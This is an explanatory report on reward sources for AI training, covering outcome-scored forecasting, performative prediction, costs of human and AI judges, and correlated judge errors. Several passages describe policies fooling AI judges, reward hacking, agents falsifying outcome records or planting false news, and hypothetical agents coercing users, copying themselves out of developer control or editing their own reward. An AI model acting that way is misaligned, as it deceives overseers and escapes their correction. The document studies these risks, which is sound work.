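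The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches for crashes by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each library has small test programs that pass these inputs to its code. Such testing can show only that a program ran without failing on the inputs it received. Claude instead proved that 239 of these test programs would finish normally on every input below a certain size, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

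EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the guarantee. The guarantee covers only inputs under 64 megabytes and the parts of each library that the test programs use. It assumes that a mathematical model of the processor and the Linux operating system is accurate. A program can also finish normally and still give the wrong result. For example, a library that reads image files could turn every photograph upside down without violating the guarantee. To rule that out, someone would first have to define formally what it means to read an image correctly.

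## Outcomes in the world, measured later

Developers can use real-world events as a feedback source. They ask the policy for a forecast, store it, wait for the event, compare the forecast with what happened, and update the policy. For example, the policy might forecast whether a strike will end by Friday. A proof checker can't settle that question, because the answer doesn't follow from any set of axioms, but on Saturday anyone can check whether the strike ended in time.

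The comparison usually uses squared error, also known as the Brier score. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a forecast of 80 per cent has an error of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. If a system estimates an 80 per cent chance of an event, its expected error is 0.16 if it reports that estimate and 0.20 if it exaggerates to 100 per cent, because by its own estimate it will be completely wrong one time in five.

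### Learning from tomorrow's events

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran this loop live with a wait of about one day. At 20:00 each evening, the system took 500 questions about the following day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be between 84 and 85°F. A model made four forecasts for each question, each time searching the web and stating a probability. At 20:30 the next evening, the system collected the outcomes from the source websites, calculated a reward for every stored forecast and used the rewards to train the model.

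The researchers did this for eight days with three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. All three became more accurate and better calibrated, meaning their probabilities came closer to how often the events happened.

Even with such short questions, the system could not retrieve about 36 per cent of the outcomes on time and discarded those questions. The models could also look up prediction markets, where people bet on future events, so they may have learned partly to copy the bettors' forecasts. Han and colleagues leave that effect for future work.

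### Training on the past

If a forecasting question takes a year to resolve, training on it live means waiting a year for feedback. Most researchers avoid the wait by using past events that occurred after the model's original training data ends. The model has to forecast them from older information, and the developer can score the forecasts immediately.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and later added about 100,000 automatically generated ones. For each market question, they picked a random date when betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative squared error of the model's forecast. They then tested the model on 1,265 later questions.

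| Forecaster | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| Model after training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 |

The trained model beat o1, a much larger model, and closed about 40 per cent of its original gap to the market, though some of that improvement may come from combining seven forecasts.

Even with a sound scoring rule, the standard group-relative training method produced many extreme forecasts. The model put 39 per cent of its forecasts below 10 or above 90 per cent, many of them at exactly 0 or 100. Turtel and colleagues attribute this to the step that divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 90 per cent chance of happening, and the group contains one forecast of 90 per cent and one of 99. The 99 per cent forecast scores 0.01 higher if the event happens and 0.17 lower if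 it doesn't, so it does worse on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both gaps the same size, so training favours the 99 per cent forecast because it scores higher nine times out of ten. When the researchers removed the division, only 8 per cent of forecasts were below 10 or above 90 per cent.

A second project from the same company, Lightning Rod Labs, needed fewer questions. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) generated 5,120 training questions from news articles, with outcomes that arrived days to several weeks after the forecast date. They used a logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. It is also a proper scoring rule, but it punishes confident mistakes more severely.

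The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 293 questions written by people for Metaculus, a forecasting website. Before training, its squared error was 0.247, barely better than always answering 50 per cent. Training reduced that to 0.179 and roughly halved the calibration error. A Qwen3 model seven times as large scored 0.211 without this training.

### When the answer leaks

Training on past events works only if the model has no access to the outcome when it predicts. The outcome can leak in obvious ways, such as through a news article with the wrong date, but it can also leak through how researchers select the questions. For example, if they collect resolved questions in March, a question about whether a minister will resign before June can be included only if the minister has already resigned, so its presence reveals the answer. In the 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues removed such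 questions from their test set. They also showed the model each training question only once, because on a second pass it would already have learned the outcome.

This source does not detect leakage. A model that finds the answer on a misdated page gets an excellent score without forecasting anything. If the model also chooses its own searches, training can reinforce searches that find such pages.

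Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let a model search the live web while it forecast 2,113 past Polymarket questions, with cut-off dates 7 to 90 days before the outcome. They filtered everything the model retrieved by blocking betting sites, removing results and sentences dated after the cut-off, and having Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, look for anything else that revealed the outcome. Haiku made no mistakes on a set of labelled examples. A policy in training would be a harder test, although it can only choose what to search for and can't write the pages that Haiku reads.

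The reward also discouraged the model from skipping difficult questions, because a forecast of 50 per cent always earned 0.75 and giving no forecast earned 0.55. The share of questions the model answered rose from 79 to almost 100 per cent.

The model trained by Afifi and colleagues had a squared error of 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50 per cent. They emphasize that it finished ahead of four commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256, but those models also did worse than 0.25. The questions were hard, because the researchers had chosen ones on which the market was undecided, yet the market itself scored 0.189. Training clearly improved calibration, but these results don't show that it produced a useful forecaster.

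When the models could see the market price, they all scored between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's score. This strengthens the suspicion that some of the improvement in the live experiment came from finding and copying other people's forecasts.

### Why an event is hard to flatter

A small research model's forecast doesn't affect the weather in Dallas. A model that can't influence an event can raise its score only by forecasting better or by exploiting errors in how the developer records outcomes. Flattery, invented evidence and hidden instructions to a grader can't raise the reward, because it depends only on the forecast number and the outcome.

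Even an AI model can record the outcomes without being open to persuasion by the system under evaluation. In *Future-as-Label*, Gemini 2.5 Flash read later news reports and decided whether each event had happened, without seeing the policy's forecasts or reasoning. Turtel and colleagues argue that its mistakes therefore add noise but give the policy no way to influence the reward. If Gemini had seen the forecasts or reasoning, the policy could probably have learned to mislead it, as policies have misled other AI judges.

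That is right about influence, but consistent errors in the recorded outcomes would still reward wrong forecasts. If newspapers rarely report on small companies, for example, Gemini might often wrongly record that nothing happened to them, and the policy could earn reward by forecasting "no" for small companies. The researchers discarded events that Gemini could not resolve with high confidence, and they acknowledge that their automated process may introduce biases.

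### When the forecast changes the event

The protection disappears if people act on the forecast. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces this concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economic activity it described. Some forecasts make themselves less accurate, as when an app predicts a traffic jam and drivers may take another road in response. Others help bring about what they predict. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of Zillow, a property website whose estimates of house prices affect what buyers pay.

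The usual guarantee that scoring rules reward honest forecasts assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper by John McCarthy that states this assumption explicitly, and notes that most later work on scoring rules also makes it.

Suppose a widely read system announces a probability *p* for an event, and the event then happens with probability 0.3 + 0.5*p*. The only accurate announcement is 0.6, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. The expected squared error is the squared gap between the announcement and the event's true probability *q*, plus *q*(1 − *q*), the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect forecaster.

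| Announcement | True probability | Error from inaccuracy | Error from uncertainty | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The system gets its best score by announcing that the event is certain. The announcement is off by 20 percentage points, which adds 0.04 to the penalty, but it also makes the event more predictable, which reduces the penalty by 0.08. The score therefore rewards the system for changing the event's probability, even when this makes its forecast less accurate.

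*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses simulations to study a family of cases that includes this example. It also proves that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this one. Under fairly mild assumptions about how announcements affect events, the announcement with the best expected score is almost never accurate, unless it is an extreme such as 0 or 1.

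The distortion is smaller when the system has less influence over the event. Suppose the event instead happens with probability 0.81 + 0.1*p*. The accurate announcement is now 90 per cent, while the best-scoring one is 95 per cent, which makes the true probability 90.5 per cent. Exaggerating reduces the expected error only from 0.090 to 0.088, so a policy learning from noisy outcomes could take a long time to learn to exaggerate.

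### Scoring rules and training methods that restore accuracy

One response is to use a better scoring rule. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, built a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a particular model of yes-or-no forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no events, a developer who knows a limit on the system's influence can choose a rule under which the forecast with the highest expected score is as accurate as desired. But how strongly such a rule rewards accuracy varies enormously with the probability, so a model might learn to forecast well near 67 per cent and poorly near 50. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee this accuracy.

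Changing how the system learns is more promising. In the first example, the system could treat the last observed frequency as fixed and announce it next time. If it first announces 100 per cent, the event happens 80 per cent of the time, so it next announces 80 per cent. The frequency then falls to 70 per cent, and the following announcements are 70, 65 and 62.5 per cent. They approach the accurate answer of 60 per cent because the system never compares how different announcements would affect the event.

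*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) summarizes a 2020 proof by Perdomo and colleagues that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if predictions affect the data weakly enough and certain other conditions hold. Without those conditions, retraining may never settle.

Training on past events gives a policy no reward for influencing them, because it can't change what has already happened. Training on live forecasts gives no such reward either if nobody sees the forecasts before the outcome. But if a company publishes a system's forecasts and also trains it on the results, the system could be rewarded for influencing events. The group-relative method should reduce this incentive as long as it scores several forecasts of the same event against one outcome. Influencing the event changes the score of every forecast in the group, so the forecast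 that influenced it gains less advantage over the others. The live forecasting experiments did not test any of this, and *Future-as-Label* states that its evaluation does not yet cover feedback loops after deployment.

Rewarding accuracy alone may not be enough, because a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Readers react to the forecast in a way that would make announcements of 10, 60 and 90 per cent all accurate. The forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so the score does not favour the 10 per cent forecast, under which the bank would probably survive. If the system keeps announcing the last observed frequency, its forecast drifts down to 10 per cent if it starts at 55, and up to 90 if it starts at 65.

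*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how the predictions affect them, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. A developer who checks only whether forecasts come true could miss the forecasts' influence on the events.

### When the system is supposed to change the outcome

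Forecasting systems seldom have much power over the events they predict, but an agent that acts is useful only if it can affect the outcome. Silver and Sutton want to train such agents on "grounded rewards", which measure the consequences of an action in the world. They consider most human feedback "prejudgement", because an expert rates the agent's advice before anyone has followed it. For example, an expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but a grounded reward could come from someone who has eaten the cake and can say whether it tastes good.

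"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that an agent can learn less when people judge its actions before seeing the results. If a health assistant finds a treatment plan that works better than experts expect, raters will mark it down, and training will discourage it. A reward based on the patient's health would reinforce the plan, and it would also protect against advice that merely sounds good.

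A grounded reward isn't necessarily hard to influence. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes profit, sales, energy consumption and "likes". Likes are a consequence of what an agent does, but the agent can win them by flattery as easily as any other form of approval.

Byrnes objects that agents could achieve many of these outcomes by terrible means. An agent rewarded for a user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps could force the user to exercise under threat of death and drug them at night. An agent trying to help someone learn Spanish over five years could copy itself and steal money around the world in case the money proved useful for teaching. The measurements in these examples may be perfectly accurate, but the reward leaves out nearly everything else the user cares about, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of incomplete targets.

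Delay makes this worse. A low reward can teach an agent not to repeat a plan, but as Byrnes points out, that is too late if the agent has already copied itself out of the developer's control or edited its own reward. Rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour, would reduce the incentive for such plans, but it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton consider one of the main benefits of their approach.

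Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on the details of the examples, which assume agents far more capable than the forecasting models in these experiments. An agent that can only send messages can't force anyone to exercise. But an agent with more ways to affect an outcome also has more unwanted ways to achieve it, and whichever works best earns the most reward.

### Records that the policy can write

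Training relies on a record of each outcome, so a policy may be able to change the record without changing the outcome. Suppose a company rewards a customer-service agent for each complaint it resolves. If the agent marks complaints as resolved, it can close them without helping anybody. A sales agent that enters its own orders could invent customers. The company would need a record that the agent can't write, such as the bank's record of payments received.

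The forecasting experiments largely avoided this problem because the models could search the web but not edit it. If an automatic system reads the news to decide what happened, an agent that can publish online might post a false report for it to find. The system would then count the forecast as correct even though the event had not happened. Unlike a leak, the false report would influence the feedback source.

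### Outcomes with many causes

Even an accurate record of an outcome may be weak evidence of whether the policy did well. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) notes that a lucky guess can turn out right and a well-supported forecast wrong. Well-calibrated forecasts of 70 per cent should look wrong three times in ten. This luck averages out over many questions, but the policy then needs more outcomes to learn from. *AlphaBet* (2026) gets more from each event by using its outcome to train an agent's decisions at several earlier points, when the agent had different information.

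Actions are harder to score than forecasts. A developer can check four forecasts for Dallas against the same day's weather. But when a health assistant could give a user any of four pieces of advice, the developer sees only the result of the one the user follows. To judge the alternatives, the developer has to compare different users or different weeks, which also differ in many other ways.

Suppose some advice adds 200 steps to a user's daily count, which has a standard deviation of 2,000. If the days are independent, the developer needs about 800 days with the advice and 800 without it before the average difference is twice its standard error. A simulator would let the developer try every action from the same starting point, but then the feedback comes from a program, which may have blind spots.

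Some errors in assigning credit for outcomes don't average out. People often ask for help after an unusually bad week, and the next week is usually better whatever they do. An assistant that offers advice only at such times will appear to help even if its advice is useless. Its reward depends partly on when it offers advice, so training can teach it to wait for bad weeks without improving the advice itself.

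*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* describes rubrics as an alternative to rewards based only on outcomes. A rubric can assess how an agent gathered and weighed evidence immediately, without depending on the luck of a single event. But if an AI judge applies the rubric by reading the agent's account of its research, the agent can again raise its score by making that account convincing.

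## What each source costs, how fast it is and what it covers

A source's price, speed and coverage determine whether it can provide most of the scores in training or only a sample. For example, tomorrow's weather is hard to influence, but a policy that learns from it can improve only once a day.

### Prices for people and models

Pay for human raters varies widely. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* listed a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates, with typical pay between $35 and $150. The site's *The AI Training Rate Card* gives a median of $90 for maths and science roles open to US residents. In law, medicine and finance, the median ranges from $24 to $300 across platforms. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour.

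The supply of experts is also limited. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Mercor claims to pay experts $86 an hour on average and about $2 million a day in total. That buys roughly 23,000 hours of work a day.

AI judgments cost far less than human ones. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared people and models at labelling hate speech in TikTok comments. A label cost 8.3 cents from people earning £9 an hour and about a tenth of a cent from GPT-5.2. For comparing summaries, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated 67 cents for a person's judgment and 6 cents for a model's. Harder comparisons cost more. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts one human preference at $1 to more than $10 and an AI one at less than a cent.

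### The sources side by side

The table marks estimates with "est." The row for paid raters uses the 419 seconds that annotators took to compare two long answers in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025). The row for experts uses *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), in which experts graded professional work that takes 404 minutes on average to produce. Reviewing it took 109 minutes, which costs $86 at median wages or $164 at $90 an hour.

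The estimates for people assume 1,000 raters working eight-hour days, with general raters earning $50 an hour. The estimates for programs assume 1,000 processor cores rented at 5 cents an hour each. They allow 30 seconds to 10 minutes for a test suite and one minute for a proof. The estimates for AI models assume that each call takes ten seconds. A judge with a critic needs nine calls, one for the criticism and eight for the judge's votes, as in DeepMind's debate training.

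| Source | Cost per score | Latency | Scores per day | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' reactions | Almost nothing | Seconds to days | 100,000 hearts per 100 million replies (est.) | Anything users ask for, but only faults they notice |
| Paid raters, two long answers | $5.80 (est.) | 7 minutes | 69,000 (est.) | Work a non-expert can judge by reading |
| Experts, professional work | $86–164 | 1.8 hours | 4,400 (est.) | Most professional work |
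| AI judge, quick verdict | $0.001–0.01 | 10 seconds (est.) | 370,000 on one graphics processor | Almost anything it can read |
| AI judge that reasons | $0.001–0.009 (est.) | Seconds to minutes (est.) | 250,000 or more on 32 graphics processors | Almost anything it can read |
| AI judge with a critic | $0.01–0.09 (est.) | 20 seconds (est.) | 40,000 on one graphics processor (est.) | Work where the judge can follow the criticism |
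| Answer checker | Far below a cent (est.) | Milliseconds (est.) | Millions on one core (est.) | Questions with a known, short answer |
| Test suite | $0.0004–0.008 (est.) | 30 seconds to 10 minutes (est.) | 140,000 to 2.9 million (est.) | Code and computer tasks with a specified result |
| Proof checker | $0.0008 (est.) | 1 minute (est.) | 1.4 million (est.) | Formal statements |
| Next-day events | Up to $0.03 (est.) | 1 day | 1,280 in one live experiment | Forecasts of events that leave a public record |

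### A run that needs a million scores

Suppose a training run needs one million scores, in 1,000 rounds of 1,000. The policy updates after each round, so the next round can't start until all the scores have arrived. With 1,000 scorers working at once, a round lasts as long as a single score takes. For paid raters, the calculation is:

- Money: 1,000,000 × 419 seconds ≈ 116,000 hours, which costs $5.8 million at $50 an hour.
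- Waiting: 1,000 rounds × 419 seconds ≈ 116 hours, or 14.5 working days.

The other rows use the same method. Only the reasoning judge's time includes the time the policy spends writing outputs and learning from them.

| Source | Money | Waiting time | Possible role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' reactions | No direct cost | 208 days at Cursor's pace of five hours a cycle | Main signal, in fewer and larger rounds |
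| Paid raters | $5.8 million (est.) | 14.5 working days (est.) | Main signal, through a reward model |
| Experts | $86–164 million | 227 working days (est.) | Sample |
| AI judge, quick verdict | $1,000–10,000 | 3 hours (est.) | Main signal |
| AI judge that reasons | $1,100–8,900 (est.) | 12 to 100 hours (est.) | Main signal |
| AI judge with a critic | $9,000–90,000 (est.) | 6 hours (est.) | Main signal |
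| Answer checker | Under $1 (est.) | Seconds (est.) | Main signal |
| Test suite | $400–8,300 (est.) | 8 hours to 7 days (est.) | Main signal |
| Proof checker | $800 (est.) | 17 hours (est.) | Main signal |
| Next-day events | Up to $25,000 (est.) | 1,000 days | Sample |

With an answer checker, nearly all the training time is spent on the policy and very little on checking answers. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths for 60 rounds of 1,024 answers, which took about three hours on eight graphics processors. At that rate, a million scores would take 42 to 55 hours.

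A leading AI company could afford $5.8 million for raters, but its hardware would sit idle all night and for seven minutes in every round. The company would do better to buy 100,000 comparisons once, for about $580,000, and train a reward model to produce the million scores. It could afford experts only for a sample. Having them review one output in every thousand would cost $86,000 to $164,000.

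Larger rounds reduce the waiting. A developer could ask about 390,000 questions about tomorrow, with four forecasts for each, and have a million scores the next evening even after losing a third of the outcomes. But all those scores would describe the same version of the policy, so they would allow only one well-informed update. Training on past events avoids this problem. With eight forecasts per question, a million scores require 125,000 resolved questions, not many more than Lightning Rod Labs used in its first forecasting study. Past events, unlike live ones, can therefore serve as the main signal for forecasting.

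### Judges that need as much computing as the policy

A careful AI verdict can cost much more than a short one. When Liu and colleagues trained policies against reasoning judges, they used 32 GPUs for the policy and another 32 for the judge, because the judge had to reason about every output the policy wrote. The policy could write up to 2,048 tokens and the judge up to 4,096.

Their runs took about 120 hours for 1,200 rounds, so 1,000 rounds, or about a million scores, would take 100 hours and use 3,200 processor-hours for the judge alone. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) gives a rental price of $2.79 an hour for a newer processor than theirs, and at that price the judge would cost about $8,900. If their batch size of 1,024 counts prompts with eight answers each, rather than single answers, a million scores would take an eighth of the time and money. The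 experiment on judges' loopholes ran a small policy and its judge on a single processor, which at the same rate would produce a million scores in 65 hours for less than $200.

Judging long work takes more than one pass. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes an AI verifier for reports, workbooks and software patches that checks each claim against the evidence over many turns, which adds waiting time. It records its findings but doesn't give each attempt a single score, so it can't yet serve as a reward. Extra work by the judge doesn't guarantee a good verdict. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), which tests AI judges on long computer tasks, the best judge reached 80.9 per cent balanced accuracy, against 50 for guessing. Access to tools helped GPT-5.5, but a smaller Qwen model judged better without them.

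### Longer work makes human scores rarer

People take about 57 seconds to give a simple verdict on an item, and about six minutes if they also explain it aloud, according to *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026). Judging an agent's work can take days. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), annotators labelled every step of 305 long computer tasks, noting, for example, whether the step made progress towards a subgoal. Labelling each run took an annotator 5 to 20 hours. Including reviews, the project took more than 5,000 hours, or over 16 per run.

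At $50 an hour, $1 million buys 20,000 hours of rating, enough for about 1.3 million simple verdicts, 172,000 comparisons of long answers or 11,000 reviews of professional work, but only 1,200 reviews of long agent runs. A million reviews of long agent runs would cost about $820 million and take 1,000 people eight years. A single pass-or-fail verdict would take less time than labelling every step, but a rater would still have to find out what the agent did.

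Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI models judge all 305 runs. This cost between $9.53 and $249.60 depending on the model, or 3 to 82 cents per run. At those rates, judging a million runs would cost $31,000 to $820,000. The most expensive judge was nearly as good as a person at telling whether the agent had completed a subgoal, with 94.1 per cent correct against the person's 95.6. It was much worse at recognizing impossible subgoals, scoring 61.9 against 91.6, because it too often treated them as achievable. A policy trained against it might therefore lose reward for correctly reporting that a task can't be finished.

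AI judges come close to matching experts when evaluating professional work, partly because experts often disagree with one another. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader that agreed with experts 66 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent agreement between experts, but they still recommend human experts as the main method.

### Verifiers as a fixed cost

Running a test takes little effort, but someone has to write it first. *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on training agents to operate graphical interfaces, notes that writing checkable tasks by hand takes a lot of work because the instruction, the starting state and the check all have to agree. The system it describes automates this work and requires every check to return 0 on the untouched starting state and 1 on a finished example.

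A check can meet both conditions and still be wrong. If the task is to rename "draft.txt" to "final.txt", a check that only tests whether "final.txt" exists returns 0 before the task and 1 after it, but it would also return 1 if the agent created an empty file with that name. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a second stage that looks for and repairs such mismatches between the check and the instruction.

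The fixed cost of writing tasks and their tests can exceed all other costs in a first training run. If an expert paid $90 an hour spends four hours writing and testing a task, the task costs $360, and a set of 5,000 costs $1.8 million. Spread over a million scores, that adds $1.80 to each, which makes the test suite far more expensive than an AI judge. After ten runs with the same tasks, the added cost falls to 18 cents per score. But a policy learns nothing from a task it always passes, so developers must keep writing harder ones as their systems improve.

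Answer keys and proof checkers spread their cost over even more uses. Competition problems often come with answers, and the same proof kernel can check proofs of every theorem, although each theorem still needs its own formal statement.

### What programs can and can't check

Programs can check maths problems with known answers, code with a specified result, formal proofs, games, and computer tasks that leave a particular file or setting behind, but they can't check most everyday work this way. *ShellBench* (2026) contains 100 everyday tasks for AI agents, and rules could check only 10 of them. The other 90 call for things like a note, a reply or an edited file, so *ShellBench* uses an AI judge with a list of true-or-false criteria. The judge agreed with people 89.9 per cent of the time, but it passed 12 of the 76 criteria that people had failed.

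Programs can check some very long tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) consists of 20 software projects that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, and automatic tests score all of them. For example, if the task is to rebuild an existing library, a program can compare the copy's behaviour with the original's. For some projects, an AI agent also tries out the interface and scores it, because usability is hard to test automatically. The reward is then the lower of the two scores, so passing the tests can't make up for a bad interface.

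Programs can partly check other kinds of work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes using an AI judge and programs to train a model to write better. The programs measure features such as sentence length and semicolon use. Training with them brought these features closer to human writing without lowering the judge's scores. But the programs cover only surface features, so they can't tell whether a paragraph makes sense.

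### Training on what can be checked

Developers who want cheap and reliable scores have a reason to train mostly on checkable tasks. Whether this neglects other abilities depends on how much of the improvement carries over to them. Yin and colleagues measured this by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 prompts at a time, changing only the prompts and the source of reward. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test open-ended replies, which an AI judge scores by comparing them with another model's.

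| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths with an answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths and chat with a reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Maths training improved conversation 45 per cent as much as chat training did on AlpacaEval, and 71 per cent as much on Arena-Hard. A model trained on 46 times as many prompts, with questions from many subjects and a program to verify the answers, still fell short of chat training, scoring 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard. Chat training improved maths almost as much as maths training did, though training with the answer checker worked slightly better on the hardest competition problems.

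*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) reports the same asymmetry. A model trained only on maths averaged 22.6 on open-ended tests, compared with 30.7 for one trained on a mixture. Training only on open-ended tasks also improved maths performance. The reward for those tasks compared the content and style of each response with reference answers.

These results probably exaggerate the advantage of chat training. No person graded the conversations in the study by Yin and colleagues, and an AI judge may have the same biases as a reward model, so some of the chat-trained model's lead could come from reward hacking. The chat-trained model did keep most of its lead on Arena-Hard after the scores were corrected for length and formatting, with 77.0 against 62.8. The starting model could also barely answer requests, scoring 4.3 before training. Part of its gain from maths training may have come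 from learning to give an orderly answer, which a finished chatbot can already do.

The asymmetry means developers can't avoid the more easily influenced sources by training only on maths and code. A system trained that way would be weaker at the open-ended work people most often want from it.

### Whether resistance costs coverage

In the table, sources that resist influence more seem to cover less. A program resists persuasion because it ignores most of what the policy writes, so it can't judge work whose quality depends on the writing. An AI judge can assess an essay because it reads the whole text, but that includes any sentences the policy wrote to sway its verdict.

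But some narrow sources are easy to influence, such as test suites that an agent can edit and ratings that only a few users leave.

Some sources resist influence better without covering less, but they take longer. Real events can settle forecasts that no program could check in advance. A customer's rating of a shopping assistant is harder to sway once the customer knows whether the product is suitable, and it still covers the same purchase.

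Paying for a stronger judge can also increase resistance, since it can be fooled less often while using the same rubric. When a correct answer is available, a small AI judge that only compares answers can cover more cases than a rule-based checker with little loss of resistance, because it recognizes correct answers that the checker would reject for their wording.

The trade-off is therefore strongest among sources that are both cheap and fast. It is hardest to avoid in long, open-ended work with a distant result, such as advice on a lawsuit that may take three years. No program can check the advice, an expert review costs hundreds of dollars, and the AI giving the advice may persuade an AI judge. The verdict comes too late to train on and depends on much besides the advice.

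## Using several sources so that one exposes errors in another

A developer can combine a cheap source with one that is harder to influence but too slow or expensive to score everything. The four main ways to do this are to reward an output only if every source accepts it, average the sources' scores, train on one source and hold another back as a check, or have the most trusted source audit a random sample. All four depend on the sources making different mistakes.

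### Requiring every source to accept

Suppose one source wrongly accepts 20 per cent of bad outputs and another wrongly accepts 10 per cent. If their errors are unrelated, both accept only 2 per cent (0.2 × 0.1). But an output that fools one source is often more likely to fool the other. If the two error rates are *a* and *b*, the share of bad outputs that both accept is

ab + r√(a(1−a)b(1−b))

where *r* is the correlation between their errors.

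| Correlation of errors | Bad outputs that both accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.25 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 8% |
| 0.67 | 10% |

In the last row, everything bad that the stricter source accepts also gets past the other, so the weaker source adds no protection.

Adding a second source also means rejecting more good work. If each source independently rejects 10 per cent of good outputs, together they reject 19 per cent. Even with unrelated errors, the pair's J (1 minus both error rates) is then 0.79, slightly below the stricter source's 0.80. A second source therefore helps little against random errors, but it is more useful against errors that a policy can exploit, because a trick now has to work on both sources.

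The formula applies to a fixed set of outputs, but training changes them. If the few bad outputs that pass both sources share a feature, the policy will produce more of them. This happened when Williams and colleagues added a harm filter to simulated user ratings and the policy found subtler manipulation that satisfied both. The sources should therefore work differently enough that the same exploit is unlikely to pass both, as with independently written proof kernels or the renaming check on the train puzzles.

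### How far AI models share errors

Many developers try to get independent opinions by using a panel of AI judges from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether such models make different mistakes, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

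Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87 per cent of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy:

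similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models that each answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82 per cent of them if their errors were unrelated. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, their similarity is 0.5.

The researchers compared each of 130 models with similarly accurate models from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. AI judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A large Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the small Qwen model 41 per cent. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, so they don't show whether the trend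 has continued.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent opinions a panel provides. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

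n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

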